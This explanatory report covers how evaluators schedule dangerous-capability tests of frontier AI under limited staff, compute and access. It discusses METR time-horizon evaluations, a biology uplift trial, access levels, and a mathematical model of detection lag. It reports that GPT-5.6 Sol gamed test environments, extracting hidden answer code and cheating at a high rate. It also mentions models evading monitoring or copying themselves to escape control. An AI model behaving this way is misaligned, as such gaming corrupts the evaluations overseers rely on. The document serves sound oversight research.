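# Scheduling dangerous-capability evaluations when evaluators have limited capacity

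## Dangerous-capability tests and the limits on who can run them

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network or making a pathogen. The evaluators who run these tests work at the companies that build AI models, and at a few independent organisations and government institutes. They do much of this testing on the most capable new models, in the short period before public release. Evaluators have few specialists and limited computing power, and new models arrive faster than evaluators can examine each one in depth. So they have to decide what to test first, what can wait and what to leave out.

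### What a test measures, and what depends on it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes the aim of dangerous-capability tests as finding out whether a model is approaching or has passed a capability threshold. The paper uses this term for a level of ability at which access to the model would significantly increase someone's power to cause severe harm, compared with existing tools. Evaluators can rarely observe the harm itself, so they set proxy tasks that should correlate with it.

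In biology, for example, evaluators cannot ethically test whether an amateur could build a bioweapon with a model's help, but they can test whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice exam on how to synthesise a pathogen, an example from Shah and colleagues. A more demanding method is the human uplift trial, in which people attempt a difficult but harmless task with and without the model. The trial measures "uplift", the help the model adds to what people already know.

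Cyber evaluations commonly use "capture the flag" challenges. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reports extensive use of them in the institute's early work, before it took its present name in February 2025. Evaluators connect the model to tools and to software that lets it act over many steps, and the model must then find a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. Scoring is automatic because the model either finds the flag or doesn't.

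Autonomous AI research is a concern because a model that could develop AI without people could speed up the arrival of still more capable models. METR, an independent non-profit that studies what AI models can do on their own, tests for this capability with software tasks of varying length. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment, and in one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The time horizon was about 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of its figures robust, but it judged that the model fell short of the level that OpenAI labels "Critical" for AI self-improvement. It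 based that judgement on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

A developer uses such results mainly to decide whether it can release a model, and with what safeguards. If the model does badly on the proxy tasks, the developer can argue that it can't cause the harm in question and that costly protections are unnecessary. If the model does well, the developer can no longer argue this and needs measures such as monitoring, limits on who may use the model, or tighter security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy). Above some thresholds, a developer needs better security just to possess the model, so a result can also affect whether it trains the model further before that security is in place.

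This works best when people agree on the threshold beforehand. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends setting it while designing the test, because a dispute then does far less damage than one during the final assessment.

A model that completes a task has shown that it can, but a model that fails may lack the ability or may not have been given the right prompt. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) therefore treats testing as a way to estimate a lower bound on how dangerous a model is. Evaluators can bring that bound closer to the truth through elicitation, which means using prompts, tools and repeated attempts to get a model to show its full ability. Shah and colleagues cite a case in which researchers improved performance on a cyber benchmark by up to twenty times, using techniques that included tools and step-by-step reasoning. They also concede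 that there is always some further way to improve a score, and that how much elicitation is enough remains an open question. This makes scheduling difficult, because a single evaluation has no natural end and could use up whatever capacity a team gives it.

### Who runs the tests

The developer's own staff usually see a model first and have the fullest access to it, but they work for the company that wants to sell it and sets its release date. The AI Security Institute gives this as a reason for having outside evaluators, who can choose which risks to examine and check the developer's claims without the same conflicts of interest.

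METR is the best-documented of the independent organisations. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced twelve of these in partnership with the developer. The other three, on the Chinese model families DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. METR accepts no payment for the work, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free use of them.

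METR acknowledges that its independence as an evaluator is limited. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

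Government institutes can contribute classified knowledge of who might misuse a model and how, which developers and non-profits usually lack. The UK institute began building its testing team in November 2023. Its American counterpart, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft, and xAI in May 2026, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* recounts. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

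In November 2026 the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the American institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), had no permanent leader, and had stopped publishing its research. In August the White House had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that it was still unpublished. Outsiders therefore have little information about how the US government chooses what to test.

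### Four resources that run short

An evaluator needs expert staff, computing power, secure access to unreleased models, and enough time before release. Money helps with the staff and computing power. METR's *Updates* record commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, a large sum for a research non-profit. Even that much money cannot postpone a release date or oblige a developer to provide a version of the model without safeguards.

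Computing power can only partly replace experts. Automated tests are easy to repeat and can cover many areas, but the AI Security Institute cautions against making strong claims based on them alone. Building them also takes expert work. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a 600-question chemistry test that experts curated and PhD-level evaluators reviewed. Its makers kept the questions private because a model that has seen a test in training can score well without the underlying ability. Some problems also require judgement throughout. More runs of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would presumably have given METR more transcripts to check for cheating.

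Extra time and effort also do not make up for missing access. To find the most a model can do, the UK institute wants a "helpful only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It also wants to be able to switch off other safeguards and train the model further on particular tasks. OpenAI gave METR something similar for GPT-5.6 Sol, as well as the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering). Even so, METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot establish whether models are learning to evade a developer's monitoring, because that takes deep access to internal systems.

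Access of this kind has to be secure, which also slows the work. The UK institute splits its staff into groups with named lists and gives each pre-release exercise a code name, so a manager cannot simply borrow staff from another group. Evaluators do face attacks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to public models, and in the other they probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

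Calendar time is probably the hardest of the four to replace, although evaluators have found partial ways around it. The UK institute designs and reviews its experiments and drafts the results report before it receives the model, so that testing can begin at once. It has also considered doing most of the work on a "proxy" model, an earlier version close enough to the one the company will release, but it admits that how close the proxy must be is an open scientific question.

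### Four decisions that are easy to confuse

Because resources are limited, evaluators have to choose which model to test, for which risk, how thoroughly, and when. A loose phrase such as "we tested the model" can hide several of these choices. Thoroughness and timing can also differ by risk. A team might examine a new model at length for cyber risk, check it quickly for biological risk, and leave autonomous research until the next version. NIST's figure of more than 40 evaluations is a count of completed work and doesn't show what each evaluation covered or how deep it went.

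In its first year, the UK institute concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones, using the computing power spent on training as a rough guide. It acknowledged that this could miss other systems that pose a risk. It gave priority to the risk areas with the greatest potential for harm, favouring those where government has special expertise and where others were not already doing the work. An evaluator who repeatedly chooses which models and risks to test ends up with an evaluation portfolio, which is the set of tests it funds across models and risk areas in a given period. The term is useful because it draws attention to what each test displaces, since another month spent testing one model's biology capabilities leaves a month less for other tests.

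Evaluators can run a screening test (a low-effort first test to see whether more is needed) or a full evaluation, with serious elicitation, realistic tasks and expert review. Tests at the UK institute ranged from automated ones that take a few days to expert work that takes several weeks. Evaluators can sometimes rely partly on an earlier result, but only if the new model is a small step from the old one. METR had found that further incremental development of models similar to GPT-5 was unlikely to pose risks through automated AI research or through models copying themselves and escaping control. It later estimated that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, saw no changes to the model's design or training that were critical to these risks, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement.

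Deciding when to test requires a trigger point, which is an event or an amount of change, such as added training compute or elapsed time, that makes a new test due. The UK institute's suggested triggers include a model outperforming the previous best on general benchmarks, a significant update such as the addition of web search, and an advance made elsewhere, such as new agent software that improves what an existing model can do. This last trigger can make a test due even when the developer has changed nothing.

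### How a backlog forms

Suppose a team can complete two full evaluations a month but receives three requests. It falls one evaluation further behind each month, so after six months it has a backlog of six. In general, the backlog is the monthly shortfall multiplied by the number of months.

The team's capacity cap, the most evaluation work its staff, computing power and secure facilities allow in a given period, is two tests a month. If the team tests models in order of arrival, a model that joins the queue behind the six already waiting will wait three months for its test to begin. A developer that plans to release the model in four weeks will probably have done so before the test starts. Raising the cap to three tests a month would stop the backlog from growing but would not shrink it.

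The alternative is to reduce the number of incoming tests. Under a deferral rule, the team may postpone or skip a test when a stated condition is met. For example, a minor update with unremarkable screening results can wait for the next major version. If the rule removes one model in three, the backlog stops growing without new staff. The risk is that one of the models set aside was dangerous.

The tolerable delay depends on the safety buffer, which is the gap that a developer keeps between a model's last measured ability and a capability threshold so that safeguards can be ready in time. Shah and colleagues explain that developers keep this buffer because evaluators cannot run tests constantly. Developers express the buffer in months or in "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in method. They then set a warning score one buffer below the threshold.

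If the buffer is six months and safeguards take four months to build, two months remain for everything else. A developer whose model reaches the warning score and then waits in the three-month queue learns of the score with three months left, one month too few to build the safeguards. If progress is faster than forecast, the model may cross the threshold before anyone has tested it. The detection lag is the delay between that crossing and a test that shows it.

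Outsiders can seldom do this subtraction for a real company. Google DeepMind's safety framework provides for "early warning evaluations" and says the company may run them more often if progress makes its safety buffer inadequate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the framework 10% for evaluation frequency, on the ground that it doesn't explain what the buffer is or what determines how often the tests take place.

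## What one evaluation costs in time, money and expert work

How often an evaluator can test depends on how much work each test takes. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives one of the more detailed accounts of that work. It lists METR's current measurements and explains how its staff make them.

### The steps of a time-horizon evaluation

METR starts by setting up access to the model. If the model is unreleased, staff set up access controls and debug unfamiliar behaviour in the developer's API, the interface METR's software uses to send requests to the model. If the developer has published the weights, staff need a hosting company that runs the model correctly and keeps no record of what METR sends, because METR's test tasks are private.

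Staff then work on elicitation. They connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and lets it act over many steps, and try it on a small "development set" of tasks. During these trials they choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures caused by the set-up rather than by a lack of ability. The development set is separate from the main test, so staff are less likely to tune the set-up to the test tasks.

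The main test set is mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks. METR starts six independent runs of each task, about 1,000 runs in all. Each run ends when the model finishes or reaches a limit on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, which developers charge for).

METR repeats each task because models are inconsistent. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and gave mixed results on the rest. With only one run per task, METR could not have told which tasks gave mixed results.

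The 1,000 runs should in theory take about a day, but METR often has to restart some of them because the software that runs the tasks breaks or a task needs fixing.

After the runs, staff check for reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide on any changes to the scores. Staff also check that the model had enough tokens to work with. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a team doing one evaluation at a time could complete at most 26 to 52 a year. METR says its capacity is limited and it may skip some releases.

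More computing power would mainly shorten the one day spent on runs. If METR could finish all 1,000 runs instantly, a one-week evaluation would still take six days and a two-week evaluation thirteen. Extra computing power might also help a little at other stages, since staff could try several scaffolds at once or have language models read more transcripts. But people would still have to arrange access, work out why a task broke, and decide whether a model's shortcut counts as cheating.

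How much review an evaluation needs also depends on how the model behaves. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other publicly tested model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

### What METR planned to spend in 2024, and what its staff have said since

In 2024 METR published an example protocol for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. METR wanted a small team to be able to complete the evaluation in about a month with a few million dollars. Elsewhere in the protocol, it gave the limits as under one month and under $2 million.

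These figures were targets, and METR based them partly on what it thought a developer would accept. It considered a month a reasonable time to pause a release or a training run. Ten evaluations a year at $2 million each would cost $20 million, and METR thought a total much higher than this might be a significant expense for the smallest frontier companies. METR also noted that a developer that tested at every doubling of effective compute, and did not want to pause training, might need several overlapping evaluations.

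The month was also a rough test of elicitation. If a developer's own team could not get much better performance from a model in that time, METR considered this moderately good evidence that nobody else would make huge gains without a large effort. It warned that the team might have missed an easy trick.

Computing power could take up a large part of the budget. METR wanted the computing budget for each task to be at least twice the cost of paying a human to do it, and its hardest tasks took a person between 64 and 256 hours. At an illustrative wage of $100 an hour, a 128-hour task would cost $12,800 in human labour, so the computing budget for one run would be at least $25,600. Six runs could cost more than $150,000. METR allowed evaluators to stop early on hard tasks when the model was obviously unlikely to succeed.

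If a developer was relying on a low score and the 95% confidence interval still included the threshold after one run of every task, the evaluator had to repeat the whole set until the interval fell below the threshold, or else treat the model as above it. Someone also had to read every run that fell short of full marks and find out why. METR called its evaluations relatively expensive and hoped for cheaper approximations, so that evaluators could reserve the full version for the highest-stakes situations.

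The change from a month to one or two weeks reflects a narrower scope as well as any gain in speed. The 2024 protocol included heavier elicitation, such as further training of the model, and METR intended it to support a decision about safeguards. The current process produces one measurement, using tasks that METR has already built.

Building those tasks is itself expensive. METR pays skilled people to attempt them to measure how long each one takes. METR researcher David Rein estimated from memory in a September 2025 podcast interview (AXRP, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*) that these attempts had cost at least tens of thousands of dollars for the main set of tasks, and possibly low hundreds of thousands. He thought creating the tasks had cost even more, whether METR wrote them from scratch or adapted real work.

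The cost rises as models improve, because a test needs tasks that the best model sometimes fails. Most of METR's original tasks took its contractors eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concluded that it had to build much longer ones. If three people each attempt a task, METR pays for six hours of work when the task takes two hours and 120 hours when it takes 40. Rein warned that tasks lasting weeks or months would become "pretty expensive" to measure this way.

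Running the model can cost much less than paying people to attempt the same tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost. At that rate, six runs of a task cost about 18% as much as one person's attempt. However, METR only has to pay for the human attempts once and can reuse the results for every later model. It has to repeat the runs and the human review for each new model.

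METR's own computing bill may be higher than this estimate implies. When the philosopher Toby Ord asked for its cost data, METR explained that it tries to show the best performance a model can reach, regardless of cost. It therefore runs each model until performance stops improving and doesn't worry much about using too much computing power. METR (2026) points out that this amounts to reporting the score at a high level of spending. The method gives no clear stopping point for a model whose score keeps rising.

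### What the computing costs, and how fast it is rising

Ordinary public benchmarks give some idea of what a single run costs. The median cost of a full run of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, is about $225 across 13 AI agents, according to *Evaluating More with Less* (2026). Tests that need more steps cost more. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports that one run of SWE-bench Multimodal costs over $2,200 for the most expensive of three frontier models. A run of GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants, can cost $2,829 on a frontier model, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026).

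Two weeks of one specialist's time at the illustrative $100 an hour would cost $8,000, more than any of the single passes. The total grows when an evaluator tests many models on many benchmarks. Hugging Face describes a leaderboard that cost about $40,000 for 21,730 runs, under $2 each, across nine models and nine benchmarks. Cost also depends heavily on the scaffold. In another project, identical tasks cost up to 33 times as much with one scaffold as with another.

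Tests of AI research ability cost extra because the model needs computing power for its experiments as well as its own reasoning. METR based one such test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers try to train a small language model faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that humans spend about $2,500 on each one-percent speed-up in that project.

The trend in prices depends on which model the evaluator wants to test. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), and competition mathematics problems. The price of reaching a fixed score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, while the cost of running the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to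 18 a year.

The cost of running the best models can rise while token prices fall, because the best models are larger and write out much longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which token prices fall by a factor of ten, but the next small gain in performance takes a hundred times as much computation. The bill for the best model then rises tenfold.

The figure of 3 to 18 calls for caution because few models are at the frontier at any time, and the paper's frontier sample has only five to seven for each benchmark. The average cost of SWE-bench Verified stayed roughly flat across all the models studied, though some now cost thousands of dollars to test. None of the three benchmarks measures a dangerous capability directly. Still, evaluators do much of their work on the newest and most capable models, and these became more expensive to test. An evaluator who only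 wants to know whether a cheap new model has reached last year's best score can expect to pay less each year.

### A laboratory trial with 153 people

Evaluators sometimes need to test whether a model helps people in a real laboratory, which takes much longer. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners with work that resembles making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials and split the work into separate tasks.

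The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience for 39 four-hour sessions. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to work out which materials they needed.

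The main measure was whether a participant completed three tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with access to the models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five who had only the internet (6.6%), so the trial found no significant benefit. More of the group with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3%), but this difference was just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a later analysis and estimated that a model multiplies a beginner's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

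The result is uncertain largely because so few people succeeded. The researchers had expected success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them, and calculated that about 75 people in each group would give them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They suggest future studies may need larger pilots or more than eight weeks.

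Participants attended 37 sessions on average, which comes to about 22,600 hours in total, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. At an illustrative $20 an hour, their pay would be about $450,000, before any spending on staff, materials or laboratory space. The researchers also needed an independent statistician to assign the groups, two coordinators to carry samples so that other staff didn't know who was in which group, and a three-member committee to decide who had attended enough sessions to be included in a secondary analysis.

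More computing power would hardly have shortened any of this, because participants had to keep cells alive through three rounds of growth and transfer and wait for them to grow. During the trial, the group with models gained access to GPT-5 on 7 August and to Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The results appeared in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues caution against using them to estimate the worst that frontier models could enable.

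An evaluator with a month before release can't run a trial like this one. Such a trial is useful mainly for checking cheaper tests. Models had already outperformed experts on biology benchmarks, yet they gave novices at most modest help in the laboratory, so a high benchmark score on its own is weak evidence of how much a model would help a novice.

### How long outside evaluators get with a model

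How much outside evaluators can do also depends on how long the developer lets them use the model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares what they can do in short and long windows.

In one to three weeks, evaluators can use existing tools, public benchmarks and basic prompting, but they will often find only obvious problems. They usually lack time to design new tests, build scaffolds for the model or repeat tests that failed. METR's time-horizon process can fit into that time because METR builds its tasks beforehand, though a few restarts could use up all the spare time.

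Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most model evaluations. That gives evaluators time to adapt and debug their methods, write tests for the specific model, and repeat runs until the results are statistically sound. Evaluators often get much less time, and Charnock and colleagues cite cases of about a week.

Longer windows also burden developers, who have to assign staff to oversee the evaluation and may have to delay the release. If a developer keeps changing the model during those 20 days, the evaluators will have tested a different version from the one the public receives. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms to save time on negotiation, and a single staff member to coordinate with the evaluators.

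They also propose three access levels:

- **Access Level 1** lets evaluators send requests to the model and read its answers and chain of thought. They can use a "helpful only" version, and they get basic information about the model. The authors think this might suit a minor update or a model that poses low risk.
- **Access Level 2** adds the ability to train the model further on the evaluators' own data and to see the probability it assigns to each possible next token. The developer also describes its own test methods in detail. This might suit a model with a significant jump in capability.
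- **Access Level 3** opens up the model's internal workings and the developer's full test reports. This might suit a model with a still larger jump, when the decision to release it depends on the results.

Access Levels 1 and 2 call for at least 20 working days, and Access Level 3 calls for more. A one-week evaluation is therefore too short even for Access Level 1, however much of the model the evaluators can see. Deeper access can make up for some of the lost time. Evaluators who can see token probabilities, for example, need fewer samples to get a precise result. But using the extra access also takes time, and evaluators are unlikely to get through hundreds of pages of internal reports in a week.

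Charnock and colleagues base these judgements on earlier research, published company practice and discussions with experts. They do not measure how many dangerous capabilities a team would find in four weeks but miss in one. Without that number, an evaluator with limited staff cannot easily decide whether to examine one model for a month or four models for a week each.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026, from 12 August to 29 October, studying how fast the company's models were improving and how much of the gain came from using AI to develop them. It could see data on training and on unreleased models, and it interviewed staff, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. METR's understanding of what might slow further progress changed several times during the work, so a review of a week or two might well have reached a different conclusion. METR's main estimate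 was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but even after 11 weeks it considered this very uncertain, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

The table compares these costs, with blank cells where the sources give no figure. Almost all the cells for staff time are blank, which makes it difficult for an evaluator to plan from other teams' experience.

| Type of test | Staff time | Computing cost | Calendar time | Source |
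|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass of SWE-bench Verified | | About $225 (median of 13 agents) | | *Evaluating More with Less* |
| One pass of SWE-bench Multimodal | | Over $2,200 for the dearest of three models | | *EarlyEval* |
| One run of GAIA on a frontier model | | Up to $2,829 | | Hugging Face |
| Automated dangerous-capability test | | | A few days | AI Security Institute |
| Expert-led dangerous-capability test | | | Several weeks | AI Security Institute |
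| Time-horizon evaluation | | | At least one to two weeks | METR |
| Autonomy evaluation, 2024 target of under $2 million in total | A small team for about a month | | About a month | METR |
| Laboratory trial with 153 beginners | | | Eight weeks of sessions, then almost six months to publication | Hong and colleagues |
| Review inside a developer | | | About 11 weeks | Infobae |

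## A mathematical model of testing with a limited budget

In *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, Paolo Bova, Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han of Teesside University built a mathematical model of what evaluators lose by skipping a test. The model uses how well a set of tests covers each level of danger to predict how late evaluators will notice that an AI system has crossed a capability threshold, and how likely they are to miss the crossing altogether. The researchers chose their numbers for illustration and did not fit the model to real evaluations.

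### From test sensitivity to an estimate of danger

The model puts all dangerous capabilities on a single scale of severity, y, and each test targets one level on it. The evaluator's estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which a test detects danger. For example, if an AI system's true level is 6 and tests detect danger at levels 2 and 4 but not at 5 or 6, the estimate is 4. Tests above the true level always come back negative, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

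Test sensitivity, r(y), describes how good the tests are at level y. It is a rate per unit of danger, so it can be greater than 1. For example, at a sensitivity of 2, the tests in a band 0.01 wide have about a 2% chance of detecting a system that has reached that band.

The estimate ends up at or below a given level only if every test between there and the true level detects nothing. To find the chance of this, divide that stretch of the scale into narrow bands and multiply together each band's chance of a negative result. As the bands get narrower, the product approaches an exponential:

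F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du)

F(ŷ) is the chance that the estimate is no higher than ŷ, and the integral runs from ŷ up to the true level. The paper derives the same formula from a differential equation. The estimate lands at a particular level only if a test there detects danger and no test above it does. The probability density f is therefore r × F. This makes r the derivative of ln F, and integrating it gives the formula.

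The integral is the area under the sensitivity curve, or the total sensitivity over that stretch. A total of 1 leaves a 37% chance of detecting nothing, a total of 2 leaves 14%, and a total of 3 leaves 5%. Each extra unit removes 63% of the remaining chance, so it reduces that chance by fewer percentage points than the unit before.

Bias is the average estimate minus the true level. By this definition it can only be zero or negative, though the paper describes it as positive, presumably meaning the size of the gap. If sensitivity is constant at k, the average shortfall approaches about 1/k as danger rises, so doubling the sensitivity halves the shortfall.

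The researchers measure the detection lag in levels of danger above the threshold. In the paper's example, danger rises by one level per time step, so a lag of 1.5 means 1.5 levels or 1.5 time steps. The average lag includes only crossings that are eventually detected. The miss probability is the chance that no test detects the crossing even when danger reaches the top of the scale. It equals exp(−S), where S is the total sensitivity between the threshold and the top.

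### An example with two evaluators

In the paper's main example, danger runs from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5. One evaluator's tests are four times as sensitive as the other's, and each evaluator's sensitivity is the same at every danger level. The text doesn't state the two sensitivities, but values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce its results.

The strong evaluator has a total sensitivity of 10 above the threshold (five levels at 2 each), so its miss probability is exp(−10), or about 1 in 22,000. The weak evaluator has a total sensitivity of 2.5, so its miss probability is exp(−2.5), or 8%. The average lag is about 0.5 for the strong evaluator and 1.5 for the weak one. When the true level reaches 5, the strong evaluator's average estimate is 4.5 and the weak evaluator's is about 3.2.

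How much these lags matter to a developer depends on how fast danger rises. Suppose danger rises one level every two months, and the threshold is the warning score from the earlier example, in which the developer had a six-month safety buffer and needed four months to build safeguards. With the weak evaluator, the developer learns that it has reached the warning score about three months late and can't finish the safeguards in time. With the strong evaluator, it learns about one month late and can still finish them.

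The paper then supposes that evaluators lack the resources to build tests for levels above 6, so sensitivity at those levels drops to 0.1. Above the threshold, the strong evaluator now has one level with a sensitivity of 2 and four with a sensitivity of 0.1. Its total is 2.4, and its miss probability is exp(−2.4), or 9%. The weak evaluator's total is 0.9, and its miss probability is exp(−0.9), or 41%.

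The weak evaluator's average lag falls from about 1.55 to 1.27, even though its tests have become worse. It now misses many of the crossings it used to detect late, and these no longer count towards the average. An evaluator that reported only its average lag could therefore look better after a budget cut.

The researchers also reverse the rates, so that sensitivity is 0.1 up to level 6 and either 2 or 0.5 at higher levels. The table shows the results of their formulas for all six cases.

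| Sensitivity | Miss probability | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.005% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 throughout | 8% | 1.55 |
| 2 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 9% | 0.47 |
| 0.5 up to level 6, then 0.1 | 41% | 1.27 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 2 | 0.03% | 1.40 |
| 0.1 up to level 6, then 0.5 | 12% | 2.17 |

With the rates reversed, the strong evaluator almost never misses the crossing, but it gives little warning beforehand. Its average estimate is only about 1.1 when the true level reaches 5, and it jumps from 1.5 to 6.0 as the true level rises from 6 to 7. A developer watching those estimates would see almost no danger and then, one step later, a system well past the threshold.

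How an evaluator distributes its sensitivity above the threshold determines the lag but not the miss probability, which depends on the total. An evaluator with a total of 2.4 above the threshold has a miss probability of 9%. If its sensitivity is 2 for the first level above the threshold and 0.1 for each of the other four, the average lag is about 0.5. If it spreads the total evenly, at 0.48 per level, the lag is about 1.6. If it saves the strong tests for the last level, between 9 and 10, the lag is about 3.4. An evaluator that wants early detection should therefore put its best tests just above the threshold.

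That advice depends on the threshold being in the right place. If a developer sets it well above the point where sensitivity drops, the paper finds a miss probability of more than 80%. With a threshold of 8, for example, only two levels remain at 0.1, so the miss probability is exp(−0.2), or about 82%. Detection is also delayed if no tests cover the range around the threshold, because it can't begin until danger reaches the next level that has tests.

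### How to spend a fixed budget

To study budgets, *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* assumes that a given amount of research effort adds about the same sensitivity at any level of danger, so evaluators can move effort predictably from easy tests to harder ones. If they could forecast exactly how dangerous the next AI system would be, they should put all their effort into tests at and just below that level. In practice, they have to allow for a range of possible levels.

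Evaluators could build tests only near the most dangerous level seen so far. The researchers find that the bias then grows over time. Evaluators use past estimates, which were too low, to guess how dangerous the next system will be, so they aim the new tests too low as well. They may also be slow to notice if danger starts to rise faster than before.

An evaluator could instead spend the whole budget on tests at the threshold. This improves the chance of detecting when a capability crosses the threshold but doesn't show it getting close. Developers get no time to prepare, and funders who see little sign of danger may cut the testing budget. The threshold might also be too high, because several capabilities that are moderately dangerous on their own could combine to cause serious harm before any of them reaches it.

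The researchers therefore recommend splitting each period's budget between tests near the current estimate, which track the trend, and tests for more severe dangers, which limit how late evaluators can detect a danger if the trend is misleading. They don't specify the split, and the best one presumably depends on how uncertain the forecast is and how long safeguards take to build.

An evaluator that starts late has to work faster to reach the same total sensitivity. If it begins testing at level 5, it can reach a total of 2.4 by level 10 with 0.48 per level. If it has no tests ready until level 8, it needs 1.2 per level, because it must do the same work in two time steps instead of five. It will also have fewer past results to guide its testing.

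Cuts to testing may not show up in the results for some time. In another of the paper's simulations, developers invest heavily in tests early on, then cut back as competition makes delays more costly. The bias shrinks at first because the early tests cover levels that AI systems have not yet reached. It then rises sharply just past the threshold, once the systems have passed the levels those tests cover. Anyone looking only at the early results would conclude that evaluators understood the danger well.

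This makes a slowdown in measured danger hard to interpret, because AI systems may be improving more slowly or evaluators may have stopped building hard tests. The paper suggests a check for cases in which measured danger is rising slowly and is still far from any threshold. Evaluators would build new tests at or near the threshold and write down beforehand what results they expect if their current estimates are accurate and if they are too low. They would then move resources according to the results. If evaluators have repeatedly underestimated new systems and the estimates are already close to the threshold, the paper suggests that governments consider requiring developers to scale up in smaller steps to gain time.

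### A budget simulation based on METR's data

*On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (Bova, 2025) extended the model using METR's time-horizon data. It replaced the abstract scale of danger with task length, measured by how long a skilled human takes. Bova simulated an evaluation every three months from 2025 to 2030, with the time horizon doubling about every seven months, following the trend in METR's early-2025 data. A task that took a human twice as long typically cost about twice as much to run.

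A full evaluation covered tasks ranging from those the AI system completed 90% of the time to those it completed 10% of the time. When the budget was too small for this, Bova dropped the hardest tasks first. Those tasks are the most expensive, so dropping them saves a lot of money while removing a fairly small part of the range. By Bova's cost formula, halving the budget for a wide range of tasks roughly halves the length of the longest task included, and cutting the budget by 90% reduces that length by about 90%.

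The threshold was a time horizon of about two weeks, and Bova compared two ways of detecting when AI systems crossed it. METR's method fits a curve to the success rates at different task lengths and estimates the time horizon from that curve. It detected the crossing promptly even after large budget cuts. The alternative, a weighted score, adds up the success rates and gives harder tasks more weight. Bova considers this close to usual practice. It worked well only with nearly the full budget. With smaller budgets it detected the crossing late, and it was more likely to miss the crossing entirely as the budget shrank.

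METR's method still works despite the cuts because it extrapolates. If a system completes almost every one-day task, its time horizon is probably well over a day, even if the evaluator's budget did not cover longer tasks. The weighted score gives a system no credit for tasks the evaluator has dropped. The estimate in the 2024 model has a similar weakness, since it can never exceed the level of the hardest test.

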